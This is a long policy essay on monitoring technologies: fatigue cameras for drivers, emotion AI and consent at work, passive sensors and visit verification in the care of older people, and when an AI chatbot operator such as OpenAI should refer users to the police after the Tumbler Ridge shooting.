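The trial measured dangerous driving, not deaths. The braking results are useful because they don't depend on the software's judgement of who was tired. Drivers found Guardian less of a threat to their privacy, but more of a hindrance, than they had expected.

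The results don't apply to every device. In a separate test on a closed track, Subaru's built-in system caught only about 10% of the most severe driving impairment and had a false alarm rate of 33%. A steering wheel that measured heart rate lost so much data that it never produced a fatigue alarm based on heart rate. A three-minute reaction test before the journey did well, and it needs no camera in the cab. Drivers who failed it later had about nine more lane deviations and up to 24 more near-crash events.

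A fatigue alarm can help without a manager seeing it, because it alerts the driver first. Alerting a dispatcher as well may prevent more accidents, since the dispatcher can order a break or send another driver. Neither use requires the company to keep the alerts for the driver's annual review.

Collecting safety data but ignoring it can also be dangerous. In July 2023 a Greyhound bus ran into three parked trucks at a rest area in Highland, Illinois, and three people died. Lockridge (2025) reports in *Driver Monitoring Tech Won’t Prevent Crashes Without Fleet Oversight*, an opinion column in a trucking magazine, that the bus's cameras had recorded 71 risky events involving the driver in the previous year. The driver's scores put him on a list of the company's 20 worst drivers. Greyhound had rules against tampering with the cameras but none on using the results to improve driving.

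The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) investigated the crash and blamed driver fatigue, poor oversight by the company and a lack of safe truck parking. In its safety recommendations, it criticised Greyhound for lacking both a policy for using driver monitoring and a progressive discipline policy, under which penalties increase with repeated offences.

Greyhound had used safety data to rank its drivers, but investigators criticized it for doing too little with what it knew. It is hard to call the ranking function creep, because the company had installed the cameras to identify risky driving. An employer that promised never to act on individual safety data would repeat Greyhound's mistake.

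Fatigue and misconduct should still lead to different responses. A company can reasonably discipline a driver who keeps speeding after coaching, but fatigue is a condition that the employer may have helped to cause. The NTSB attributed this driver's fatigue to long hours awake and an irregular schedule of work and rest, though Lockridge notes that he apparently hadn't used the hotel room Greyhound provided for his rest period. Drivers have less reason to hide from the camera if a fatigue alert leads to a break and a look at the schedule than if every alert risks a reprimand.

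Research on drivers fits this approach. Walton College's *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* summarises interviews with 25 managers and later conversations with drivers. The technology improved safety when companies used it for coaching and decisions, but drivers might avoid it when companies integrated it badly. *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, a report for Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR), found that most drivers preferred alerts about specific unsafe events to continuous surveillance.

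This evidence gives little support to software that infers an office worker's mood. A driver's closing eyelids are a visible sign of immediate danger, and researchers can count the near-crashes that follow. A gloomy email involves no comparable visible sign, immediate danger or countable outcome. Roemmich and colleagues note that the claimed benefits of emotion AI for organisations aren't scientifically well established. The European Union bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

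### Why consent means less at work

Only one of the six interviewees who knew about emotion AI at their workplace said the employer had asked for consent. His call centre gave workers a consent form for monitoring their emotions through their webcams. He said workers had to sign it to keep their jobs, and that one coworker had to leave over it.

Consent normally justifies a practice because the person could have refused. A signature on that form showed only that the worker wanted to stay employed. One participant in the survey called employees' consent "largely illusory" because employers have so much control over them and face so few checks. The psychologist Genevieve Bartuski told TechRadar that even an optional programme relies on "coercive consent" if refusing could count against an employee.

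Refusing meant losing the job at the call centre, while in West Virginia it would have cost up to $800 a year. Even when there is no penalty for refusing, people can feel pressure if others can see their choice. If 195 of 200 employees join a stress programme, a manager with the list of names knows which five didn't, and may wonder what they are hiding.

An employer can make a meditation app or support chatbot truly optional by letting people join through the vendor and never learning who did. This can't work for a camera that must identify a tired driver, so the employer needs a reason that would justify the camera even if the driver objected, such as the danger to other people on the road. It also needs limits that someone else, such as a union or elected representatives, can defend. NHVR's report also stresses working with drivers instead of imposing the technology on them. Otherwise,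 drivers may soon have no say. FreightWaves' *NTSB to Feds* reports that the American safety board has recommended that regulators require monitoring systems in trucks.

Workers who can't refuse monitoring may hide what they feel. The therapist Amy Sutton told TechRadar that monitoring could start a spiral in which people work harder to conceal low mood and feel worse as a result. At the call centre with the consent form, employees were careful to complain about the software only in person, where it couldn't record them, so a dashboard there might have shown less distress even as they became unhappier.

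### Questions to settle before adoption

Employee representatives should see the answers to these questions before the employer signs a contract, while the employer can still change the product or reject it.

- Who needs the individual result? If the employee can act on it alone, as with an early sign of relapse, the contract should prevent the employer from getting it.
- What does refusing cost, and who finds out? The employer should state the cost in money, including lost rewards, and check whether any manager can see a list of participants.
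- Would people use it without rewards or penalties? PEIA decided that Go365 wasn't worth paying for on those terms. A trial period without either would show whether employees want the product.
- Can a result affect pay, promotion, shifts or dismissal? If the answer is no, the employer should put that in its employment rules and deny access to anyone who makes those decisions.
- Which safety alerts require action, by whom and how quickly? Greyhound had no such policy. The answer should treat fatigue separately from speeding or phone use, and start with a break.
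- Who can change the working conditions that cause the flags? If a survey shows exhaustion on the night shift, someone with power over the schedule has to receive it. Otherwise the employer is collecting complaints that nobody can resolve.
- How much must an employee reveal to explain a flag? The pregnant healthcare worker should have been able to speak to an occupational health nurse, who could have told her manager only what adjustments she needed.
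- Who can search the AI assistant's logs? The employer should list the permitted reasons, require a second person to approve each search, and tell employees before they start using the assistant.
- Does the evidence come from similar work? A trial of eyelid cameras in trucks supports eyelid cameras in trucks. A vendor selling mood scores for a call centre should have to show that they led to better conditions or health for call centre workers.
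- What are drivers and other staff told about surveillance? NRMA's advice includes assuring drivers that cameras "are not intended as a form of surveillance". A camera pointed at someone's eyes all day is surveillance, even if it saves their life. Employees would learn more from a list of everything an alert can lead to.
- Who can reject the next change? PEIA's penalty moved from having a doctor to having acceptable test results within a few years. Employee representatives should have to agree before the employer adds a recipient, a measurement or a penalty, and they should compare it with the original purpose, not with last year's rules.

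## Checking a feature before it is used in the care of older people

Older people often live with monitoring devices chosen by someone else, such as a daughter or a housing organisation. A device meant to protect one person may also record the care workers and visitors who use the same rooms.

### What the devices report

The simplest devices are movement sensors. *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values* (Berridge, Chan and Choi, 2019) describes one such system, QuietCare. Its five sensors monitor the bathroom, bedroom and apartment doors, the refrigerator and the room temperature. Relatives and social workers can look up changes in a resident's usual movements. The system also raises an alert if, for example, she doesn't leave her bedroom in the morning or stays in the bathroom too long. A call centre then phones her, and if she doesn't answer, it tries her family contacts.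 In some cases it calls an ambulance.

Researchers call this monitoring passive because the resident doesn't have to do anything, whereas someone with a pendant alarm must press a button. The sensors could show a son how often his mother gets up at night, even though they take no pictures.

Cameras and voice assistants collect more information. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes home cameras that tell people from pets, summarise events and detect crying. Smart speakers keep a history of what people ask them, and newer ones retain details between conversations.

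Companion robots such as ElliQ ask older people about their mood and health. Someone who would not tell her daughter that she feels low may tell a robot, because the conversation seems like a chat. Before buying one, a relative or provider should tell it "I slept badly and I feel low", then check what appears in the family's app and on the provider's screen. The older person should also be shown what appears in both places.

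### Why residents accepted or refused sensors

Clara Berridge, a social work researcher, studied QuietCare in six subsidised apartment buildings in an American city. The housing organisation had offered it for six years, at $5 to $15 a month. Only 23 residents were using it at the time of the study, although the buildings had more than 200 Russian-born residents alone. The researchers interviewed 41 people, some more than once, for a total of 49 interviews: 20 residents (five of whom had stopped using the system), 11 emergency contacts, mostly relatives, and 10 staff.

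Social workers said that English-speaking and American-born residents accepted the sensors because they had fallen before and hoped the system would help. Many Chinese and Korean residents accepted them to please the social workers. One Chinese-speaking social worker said these residents accepted the system because she had promoted it, though she knew they didn't like it. The social workers also connected these residents to public services and were among the few people outside the residents' families who listened patiently. Nobody threatened these residents, but they found it hard to refuse someone they relied on.

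None of the Russian-born residents accepted. Most already had an emergency button paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, and they wanted help from a person. A social worker said they would ask why they should depend on "a piece of plastic" for their lives. These explanations come mainly from staff describing whole groups of residents, so they are better evidence of how staff promoted the system than of what Russian or Korean people want.

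Staff carefully avoided the words "monitor" and "image", and compared the sensors to the ones that open the building's automatic doors. The comparison is fair to the hardware, but it leaves out that these sensors can lead to a phone call to someone's daughter.

Berridge (2016) found in *Breathing Room in Monitored Space* that staff also kept quiet later, when an alert led them to check on a resident. They chose not to tell her why they had come because they worried that she would feel her privacy had been invaded and become dissatisfied with the system. They also knew that many residents didn't understand how much the system could do and would be alarmed to find out, so those residents had not given informed consent.

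Relatives may make this worse by assuming that a parent can't follow an explanation. Berridge (2021) reports in slides for a talk that every adult child in another of her studies underestimated how well their parent could understand the technology's basic functions. One daughter said of telling her mother the details, "the less, the better". The two findings are consistent if residents could have understood the system but nobody explained it properly.

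Berridge (2015), in *Active subjects of passive monitoring*, describes residents who refused the sensors, quit using them, or creatively "misused" the system. Many users found that it was built on assumptions about how older people live, disrupted their days and threatened their freedom to behave as they liked. *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring* cites a related warning that people under monitoring may "normalize" their behaviour. A woman who wants to stay in bed until noon may get up at eight to avoid a phone call, and her record will show a healthy routine.

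Some residents gave up the system because of false alarms. Chinese and Korean residents did so at the highest rate, partly because the alarms interrupted their children at work or sent them on long drives. The residents, not their children, asked to stop. The call centre also always spoke English first, even to people who didn't understand it. One social worker taught residents to shout "Chinese!" in an emergency.

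A Korean-speaking woman was out when a false alert brought an emergency crew, who broke down her door. The building's superintendent told her to pay for the damage, and she didn't speak enough English to argue. She was still upset two years later.

### When the device watches the care worker

A camera that a family installs to protect an older person will also record whoever bathes and feeds her. He et al. interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain who worked in homes with AI-driven devices. Only six were caregivers, and many of the examples concern children, so the study is indirect evidence about the care of older people.

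Some live-in workers worried that crying detection would be used to measure their performance. An alert that tells a parent that a baby is crying also records how long the nanny took to respond. If the same feature were used for a man with dementia who calls out at night, the log could count against his carer in a dispute. The camera would be unchanged, but it would be watching a new person and its records would have a new consequence. Under the standard for documented reuse, this is only a possibility, because the workers described a fear and did not report a case in which an employer had used the alerts this way.

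He and colleagues had more direct evidence that workers' data remains after a job ends. One nanny found a previous worker's data still stored in her employer's smart speaker and wondered what it would keep about her. The researchers also blame the agencies that place workers. Contracts mentioned "CCTV" or "security systems" without saying that the devices could interpret sounds or behaviour, and some migrant workers felt unable to object because they could lose their job or their visa.

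The workers saw benefits too. A recording can protect a caregiver against a false accusation, and some felt safer with hallway cameras when the employer had explained them. One caregiver complained about a camera that covered a bathroom, and the employer acted on the complaint. He also put a camera in his own parent's home and kept it away from private spaces. The researchers didn't interview employers or inspect any devices, so the study can't show how often employers check the footage.

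### Whether visit verification is function creep

Monitoring can also spread from the worker to the older person. Electronic visit verification (EVV) is a telephone or computer system that confirms that a home care worker arrived and did the approved tasks. In 2016 Congress required every state to use it for Medicaid-funded personal care, such as help with dressing and bathing. *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (Miller, Breslin and Chapman, 2021) estimates that EVV affects 4.8 million people with disabilities, many of them older.

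Some states' apps use GPS to check where the worker is. OnLabor's *Electronic visit verification surveils homecare workers and clients* explains that some of these apps only let the worker clock in or out inside a boundary around the client's home. This may be a problem for a client who wants to meet her worker at the shops. In a 2020 survey, home care clients reported going out less for fear of breaking these rules.

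Alexandra Mateescu, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, interviewed advocates, activists, and twenty workers and clients. Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification* concludes that tracking workers also tracks their clients, and that an atmosphere of suspicion has had a chilling effect on clients' daily lives. Mateescu's *Working against the Clock* (2024) adds that the checks leave detailed records of clients' habits.

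Checking bills was one of the system's purposes from the start, so this is not function creep. Federal inspectors had raised concerns about fraud in these services since at least 2006. Between late 2012 and 2016 they opened more than 200 investigations, which involved patient harm and neglect as well as fraud. Congress then required the systems to record the type of service, who gave it, who received it, the date, the place, and the times it began and ended.

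States have since made the consequences harsher. Terzaghi (2026) of the National Alliance for Care at Home, a trade group, reports in the slides *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification* that since April 2026 Missouri has refused to pay any claim without a matching visit record. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid has also encouraged Maine to search visit data for unusual patterns. Both are stricter ways of doing what Congress openly asked for, so neither is a good example of creep.

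The effect on clients is a better candidate for a change of purpose, since the law doesn't require GPS and states may collect more than it demands. But the law did require a record of where each visit took place, and disability groups warned about privacy while states were still introducing the systems. The monitoring of clients was therefore a foreseeable result of the original design. An auditor who asked only whether the purpose had changed would miss this harm, so an audit also needs to check who else the system tracks.

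Miller and colleagues interviewed 12 clients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas. Some workers couldn't help a client to the toilet at the start of a shift because they had to log in first. Others were paid late or the wrong amount because of system errors. But some interviewees valued the system for older people with cognitive limitations, who may not notice that a worker has left early. When it worked, it also kept more accurate records than paper timesheets.

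The Congressional Budget Office projected that the policy would save only $290 million over ten years, or about $6 a year for each of the 4.8 million people affected. The National Alliance for Care at Home, which would benefit from lighter rules, is still asking for a federal report on whether the policy has saved any money.

### Whether sensor data has cost anyone care

Families and advocates may fear that a provider will use sensor data to cut an older person's care hours or move them into a care home. A documented case would need to show the person's care before and after such a decision, and that the decision relied on the data. Berridge and colleagues describe no such case among the QuietCare residents. *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring* lists less hands-on care and reduced access to services among the potential risks, which is a reason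 for precautions but not proof that either has happened.

The closest case in Berridge's buildings involved the device itself, not its data. A Russian-born resident angrily asked a social worker why the organisation had offered only sensors to a neighbour who needed a home aide. The neighbour didn't qualify for Medicaid and couldn't afford an aide. The sensors took no care away from her, but they were what the organisation could offer in place of the care she needed.

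Cuts to care based on sensor data would also be hard to find. At a care meeting, a daughter might mention three bad nights from the sensor data, and the minutes might record only that the family is worried. A provider can make such decisions visible by requiring staff to write down any sensor data they relied on and to show it to the older person.

### The case for monitoring

A fall can leave someone on the floor for hours, and a pendant alarm is useless if it is on the bedside table. Passive sensors may raise an alarm when the person can't. They may also let people stay in their own homes, which many older people value more than privacy from a motion sensor.

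The evidence on falls is promising but weak. *A Passive Monitoring System in Assisted Living Facilities* (Patel and Gunnarsson, 2012) compared two similar facilities over a year, one with QuietCare and one without. The one with QuietCare had significantly fewer falls per week, kept more of its residents and showed a trend towards fewer hospital stays. But Patel worked for GE Healthcare, whose parent company's name was on the product. With only one facility in each group, better staffing or healthier residents could also explain the difference. Assisted living facilities also have staff nearby, so the result may not apply to someone who lives alone.

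In *Stakeholder Perspectives on In-home Passive Remote Monitoring to Support Aging in Place*, a study from New Brunswick, Canada, all four groups interviewed said that the CareLink Advantage system helped clients stay at home longer or avoid a nursing home altogether. One participant said it had kept a woman in her home until she died. But caregivers reported no change in health care use, and the province had no formal process for measuring effects on clients' health. Nobody can tell from these interviews how long the same clients would have stayed at home without the system.

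Sensors can also pick up signs of illness. *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring*, a systematic review, describes studies in which people with mild cognitive impairment used the bathroom and kitchen more than others, slept less soundly and missed more medication. Early warning could help a doctor and allow the person to plan while she still can.

A system that a family installed to detect falls could later be used to look for dementia, possibly without new sensors. A resident's consent to have her son told if she falls does not cover telling her landlord that her memory may be failing.

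### Consent when memory is failing

Berridge's team left four QuietCare users out of its interviews because of serious health problems and dementia. This was understandable, but the interviews therefore contain the least information about the people whose consent is most doubtful.

A diagnosis of dementia doesn't settle whether someone can consent. In England and Wales, the test under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether a person can understand the information relevant to a particular decision, remember it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Remembering it for a short time can be enough. Someone may therefore be able to decide about a sensor on her front door but not about selling her house, or may manage either decision better in the morning. Other countries and American states have their own rules, so a provider needs local legal advice.

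Suppose Ruth is 82, lives alone and has early dementia. Her son wants sensors on her bedroom and bathroom doors. Someone she doesn't depend on should explain the sensors to her, in her first language, at the time of day when she is most alert. Showing her is better than telling her, so they can open the bathroom door, wait for the alert and let her read the message on her son's phone. Then they can ask her to explain in her own words what will happen if she stays in the bathroom too long.

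Ruth should be able to accept some parts of the feature and refuse others. She might accept the bedroom sensor, refuse the bathroom one, and let her son, but not the housing manager, get alerts. While she can still decide, someone should also write down what she would want once she can't. She may accept a camera in the kitchen if she needs it to stay at home, but never one in the bedroom, even if refusing means moving to a nursing home.

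Her consent needs renewing because she may forget the sensors exist and her needs will change. A conversation every three months is a reasonable starting point, with an extra one after a hospital stay, a marked change in her memory, or whenever the system gains a function or shares her data with someone new. A carer can also remind her briefly during ordinary visits. If she is surprised to hear about the sensors every time, the provider should stop relying on the form she signed in spring.

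At some point Ruth may no longer be able to decide, even with help. Under English law, being her son doesn't entitle him to decide for her. He needs formal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney that covers the decision. Whoever decides must act in her best interests, consider her past and present wishes, and look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same thing. A sensor that detects a fall without taking pictures should therefore be considered before a camera.

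She can still object after that point. If she unplugs the sensor, covers it with a towel or becomes distressed when she notices it, staff should review whether to keep using it, rather than treat her reaction as a fault to repair. They may decide to keep the sensor because she has twice wandered into traffic at night, but they should try something less intrusive first, record their reasons and set a date for another review.

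### Questions to settle before installing it

The older person should help answer these questions as far as she can. A relative or provider who can't answer one of them should wait before installing the device.

- Who will ask for her consent? QuietCare's social workers were responsible for getting residents to adopt it, and some residents said yes for their sake. The person who asks should have no target to meet and no control over her housing or care.
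- Will staff tell her why they have come? If an alert brings someone to her door, they should say so. A provider that expects the explanation to upset her should fix the consent before it collects more data.
- Does the device replace a visit? The care plan should list the visits she gets now and rule out any cut based on sensor data alone. A person should reassess her face to face first, with someone there to speak for her if she wishes.
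- What else could the data reveal? The family and provider should agree with her whether anyone may look for signs of dementia, and who would tell her.
- Who else will the device record? Care workers should know what it can detect before they accept the job. A live-in worker needs a bedroom and bathroom without cameras, and a written rule on whether alerts can count in a dispute about her work.
- Can she still go out? Someone should test a visit that starts at a café or a friend's house. If the system marks it as a violation, the provider should change the settings or find another way to confirm the visit.
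- What happens after a false alarm? A key safe or a neighbour with a key could save a door, and the contract should say who pays if a crew breaks one. The call centre's first words should be in a language she understands.
- How can she stop it? Someone should show her how to pause the device and check that she can do it alone. They should also tell her what help she will still get if she gives it up, because she may otherwise keep it for fear of losing everything else.

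## Deciding when to tell the police

Unlike a parent, counsellor or carer, a police officer who receives an alert can enter a home and detain the person inside. An unnecessary alert to the police can therefore do more damage than one to anybody else, but the police may be the only people who can stop an attack. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to alert the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days that month, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account instead.

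On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, injured around two dozen other people and killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later, according to Mother Jones (2026). After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

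Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa on 24 February and came away disappointed. The justice minister threatened new legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), replied by letter two days later. She wrote that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", that its criteria for referring accounts to the police were now "more flexible", and that it would refer the same account if it found it today. She also promised the Canadian police a direct contact and said OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return. British Columbia's premier called the changes "cold comfort" to those affected, The Logic reported.

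The two sides disagree about who made the decision in June 2025. Seven victims' families sued OpenAI in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school followed in September. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the newer complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the RCMP and the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies this and says public relations played no part. British Columbia has also sued, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

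Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved lives. The police had visited the shooter's home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs, and at one point they confiscated guns there. The household later got those guns back, though she used others in the attack. One more warning might have changed little. But this history is the best argument for a referral, because OpenAI knew what she was writing, the police knew about the fire and the guns, and nobody knew both.

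### How OpenAI's threshold changed

OpenAI has described its threshold for telling the police in four slightly different ways.

| Date | What would lead to a referral |
|---|---|
| June 2025, as O’Leary later described it | "Credible and imminent planning" |
| August 2025, OpenAI | An "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", which OpenAI "may" refer |
| 26 February 2026, O’Leary | An "imminent and credible risk", even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing |
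| 28 April 2026, OpenAI | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", in which case "we notify law enforcement" |

Changing the test from planning to risk gives reviewers much more discretion, because they can point to planning in a conversation but have to judge the person who wrote it to assess risk. The April wording also turns "may refer" into a commitment and drops the words "serious physical", although OpenAI may not have meant that as a change.

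OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" in every revision, but it fits the Tumbler Ridge case badly. The killings came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who judged in June 2025 that no attack was imminent was right in the ordinary sense of the word. If OpenAI would refer that account today, it must now be using "imminent" more loosely. Both recent statements mention a "potential risk" of violence, but a risk is already only a possibility, so almost any threat could qualify as one. The real threshold must be in the "structured criteria" that OpenAI says its investigators use, which the April statement doesn't list.

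OpenAI acknowledged the change fairly openly, but late. O'Leary dates the work on new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so it began before the killings. Someone who relied on the August policy when confiding a violent fantasy to ChatGPT that winter may have been relying on outdated criteria.

Canada's AI minister then made a broader request. In March 2026, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the minister wanted OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. This review might find another planned attack, but an angry message from eleven months earlier is weak evidence of what its writer intends now. A defensible review would cover only cases that reviewers had already escalated, and would check for recent signs of danger before sending anything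 to the RCMP.

### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI published its first count of referrals to law enforcement on 30 October 2026. *Community safety report and new protections for teens* reports over 200 referrals between July and September. If ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, that is about one for every 4.5 million users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists only 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of the year.

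As Bot Mutiny points out, the post doesn't break down the referrals by outcome or place, or give a figure for an earlier quarter. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell whether the flexible criteria increased the number of referrals, or how often the police found any danger. The outcomes matter more than the total. If the police found a real plan behind most referrals, the threshold would probably be too strict, since many of the slightly less obvious cases that OpenAI didn't refer would also be real. If they found a real plan behind one in a hundred, OpenAI would be sending officers to many harmless people.

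OpenAI claims that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and banned him from approaching his son.

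His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because the replies could show that he was using ChatGPT to write fiction, or that the chatbot encouraged him. An operator that faces lawsuits over its chatbot's answers also has an interest in leaving them out.

### Danger to others and danger to oneself

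OpenAI may tell the police about a user who seems likely to attack somebody, but when a user is suicidal it normally alerts no one beyond a linked parent or a trusted contact. In August 2025 it gave privacy as its reason, and in its April 2026 statement it still mentioned police referrals only for danger to others. The possible exception is a suicidal teenager whose parents it can't reach.

Other operators have different rules for when to call the police. If nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may send the police to a student who is only a danger to herself. A buyer should ask separately when an operator would call for medical help and when it would call the police, because a promise to "contact emergency services" could mean either a paramedic or an armed officer.

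Some users belong on both paths. Mother Jones notes that suicidality is a core factor in many mass shootings. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025 had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and asked it what happens legally to school shooters and when the student union would be busiest.

Reviewers could be required to have evidence of danger to others, separate from any suicidal thoughts, before they consider the police. "I want to die and I hate everyone at work" would not be enough, but questions about when the office is full might be. With that evidence, reviewers can take suicidal thoughts into account. They should also mention them in the referral, because officers need to know that the person they are about to meet may want to die.

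Operators can also intervene without telling anyone. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on seriously hurting another person, and may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. This avoids sending police to someone by mistake, but the person can switch to another chatbot, whose operator will have no record of the earlier chats.

### What happens when police check on someone

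The case for keeping the police away from suicidal users rests on the risk that officers may injure or kill them. In *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police in the United States, 2015–2020*, Ward and colleagues (2024) reviewed public records of shootings in which American police injured or killed someone. Police shot an average of 1,769 people a year, and 55% of them died. Shootings during wellbeing checks and shootings of people with behavioural health needs were among those most likely to be fatal.

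These figures cover only encounters in which police opened fire. The study doesn't count the checks that ended with a conversation or a lift to hospital, as the great majority surely do, so it can't give the risk of a single visit. It does show that a call made for someone's welfare can get them killed. This also happened in Canada in June 2020, when an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. He said she had approached him with a knife, and prosecutors didn't charge him.

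A police visit is riskier when the operator requesting it knows little about the person. The operator may not know the user's address, whether there is a gun in the house, or whether the user speaks the officers' language. A sister or a flatmate often knows all of this. If a user is a danger only to herself, the operator should therefore try her own contacts, a crisis team and an ambulance before the police, and should call the police only if her life is in immediate danger. This order depends on the earlier steps working. The Youth AI Safety Institute got no parental alerts from its new test accounts, and an operator whose alerts fail will feel pressure to call the police instead.

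### The case for a duty to report

No law required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that American law lets providers disclose messages if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require them to. Canadian law is similar. Each company therefore writes its own rule and can change it at any time. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them.

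The best-known precedent comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned him and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later the student killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. This can mean warning the intended victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

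The argument applies quite well to AI assistants in one respect. Friends and strangers can often see a threat on social media and report it, but usually only the operator can see and report a threat in a private chat. An operator that has read the threat, discussed it and banned the user also can't claim that it didn't know.

But a therapist has met the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while a reviewer has only a transcript. California later limited therapists' duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, a narrower standard than OpenAI's current criteria. In Tarasoff's case, somebody did tell the police, but nobody warned her. An operator will seldom be able to warn the person threatened, since it may not know who "my ex" is or how to reach her.

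Van Dort proposes a tipline for threats, modeled on American child protection law, with independent experts deciding what the police should see. Under that law, providers that learn of child exploitation material must report it to a national tipline, which forwards it to the police, and large providers face fines of up to $850,000 if they don't. OpenAI sent the existing tipline 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026.

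Having independent experts decide, rather than company executives, would be a real improvement. The comparison with exploitation material has limits, because possessing that material is itself a crime and software can recognise known images, whereas a violent sentence may be a crime, a joke or part of a novel. Van Dort would have providers report whatever their algorithms flag as a serious threat. At the error rates described earlier, this would overwhelm the experts with false alarms and give a new organisation a large collection of people's worst thoughts. It would be better to report only after human review. Fining companies for missed reports but not for mistaken ones would lead them to report everything.

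Legislators have moved more cautiously. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would make chatbot companies act "responsibly" and require crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Such a protocol could include calling the police, or it could just provide a helpline number. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier had asked for federal rules on when companies must contact the police, and that its attorney general said the bill fell short of what the province wanted. In the European Union, Van Dort notes, large platforms must already inform the authorities about content that suggests a serious threat to life. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits also give courts a chance to impose a duty before any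 legislature does, as California's courts did on therapists.

### The case against

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to let Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference with an AI chat. He thought OpenAI's high threshold sounded "quite reasonable" given what was known at the time. He wants companies to explain their standards publicly, so that learning them doesn't require a meeting with a minister.

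The police may also struggle to use the information they receive. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, doubts they have the expertise to evaluate much of it, especially when it comes from people with mental health problems. Michael German, a former FBI agent who investigated violent extremists, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and the police have often failed to react properly to genuine reports. Tumbler Ridge could be an example, since officers had visited the home and taken away guns. Opponents of a duty to report can still hold operators responsible. German believes AI companies should be liable when their chatbots encourage harm.

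A duty to report could make violence more likely if dangerous people stop talking. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards tested this for therapists by comparing American states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times. He found that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5%, and suggests that patients may have avoided treatment that would have kept them from violence. This is only one study, and the states that passed such laws may have differed in ways he couldn't measure. Chatbots also aren't therapists, and they have made things worse with some violent users, so it might do less harm if dangerous people stopped talking to them. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more reporting would always mean fewer deaths.

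Neither side's best argument supports the extreme version of its position. The operator should have to pass serious threats to other people on to someone qualified to assess them, because only the operator can see them. That doesn't justify sending every violent message to the police. It also gives no reason to report suicidal users to the police, because the person in danger would then have to face the officers.

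### What each part of a threshold costs

Suppose an operator's reviewers escalate 1,000 accounts in a year for possible violence, and ten of these users will go on to attack someone. These numbers are invented. A strict rule for telling the police requires a target, a means and a time, while a flexible rule accepts any two of them.

| | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to the police | 40 | 400 |
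| Future attackers referred | 4 | 8 |
| Future attackers missed | 6 | 2 |
| People referred who would not have attacked | 36 | 392 |

Under the flexible rule, the operator reports four more attackers and 356 more people who were never going to hurt anyone, or 89 for each attacker. If the police stop half the attacks they hear about, there are 178 mistaken referrals for each attack prevented. Many people would accept 178 awkward phone calls to prevent a school shooting, but they might not accept 178 armed visits at night. The right threshold therefore depends on how the police respond, which the operator doesn't control but can find out before choosing a threshold.

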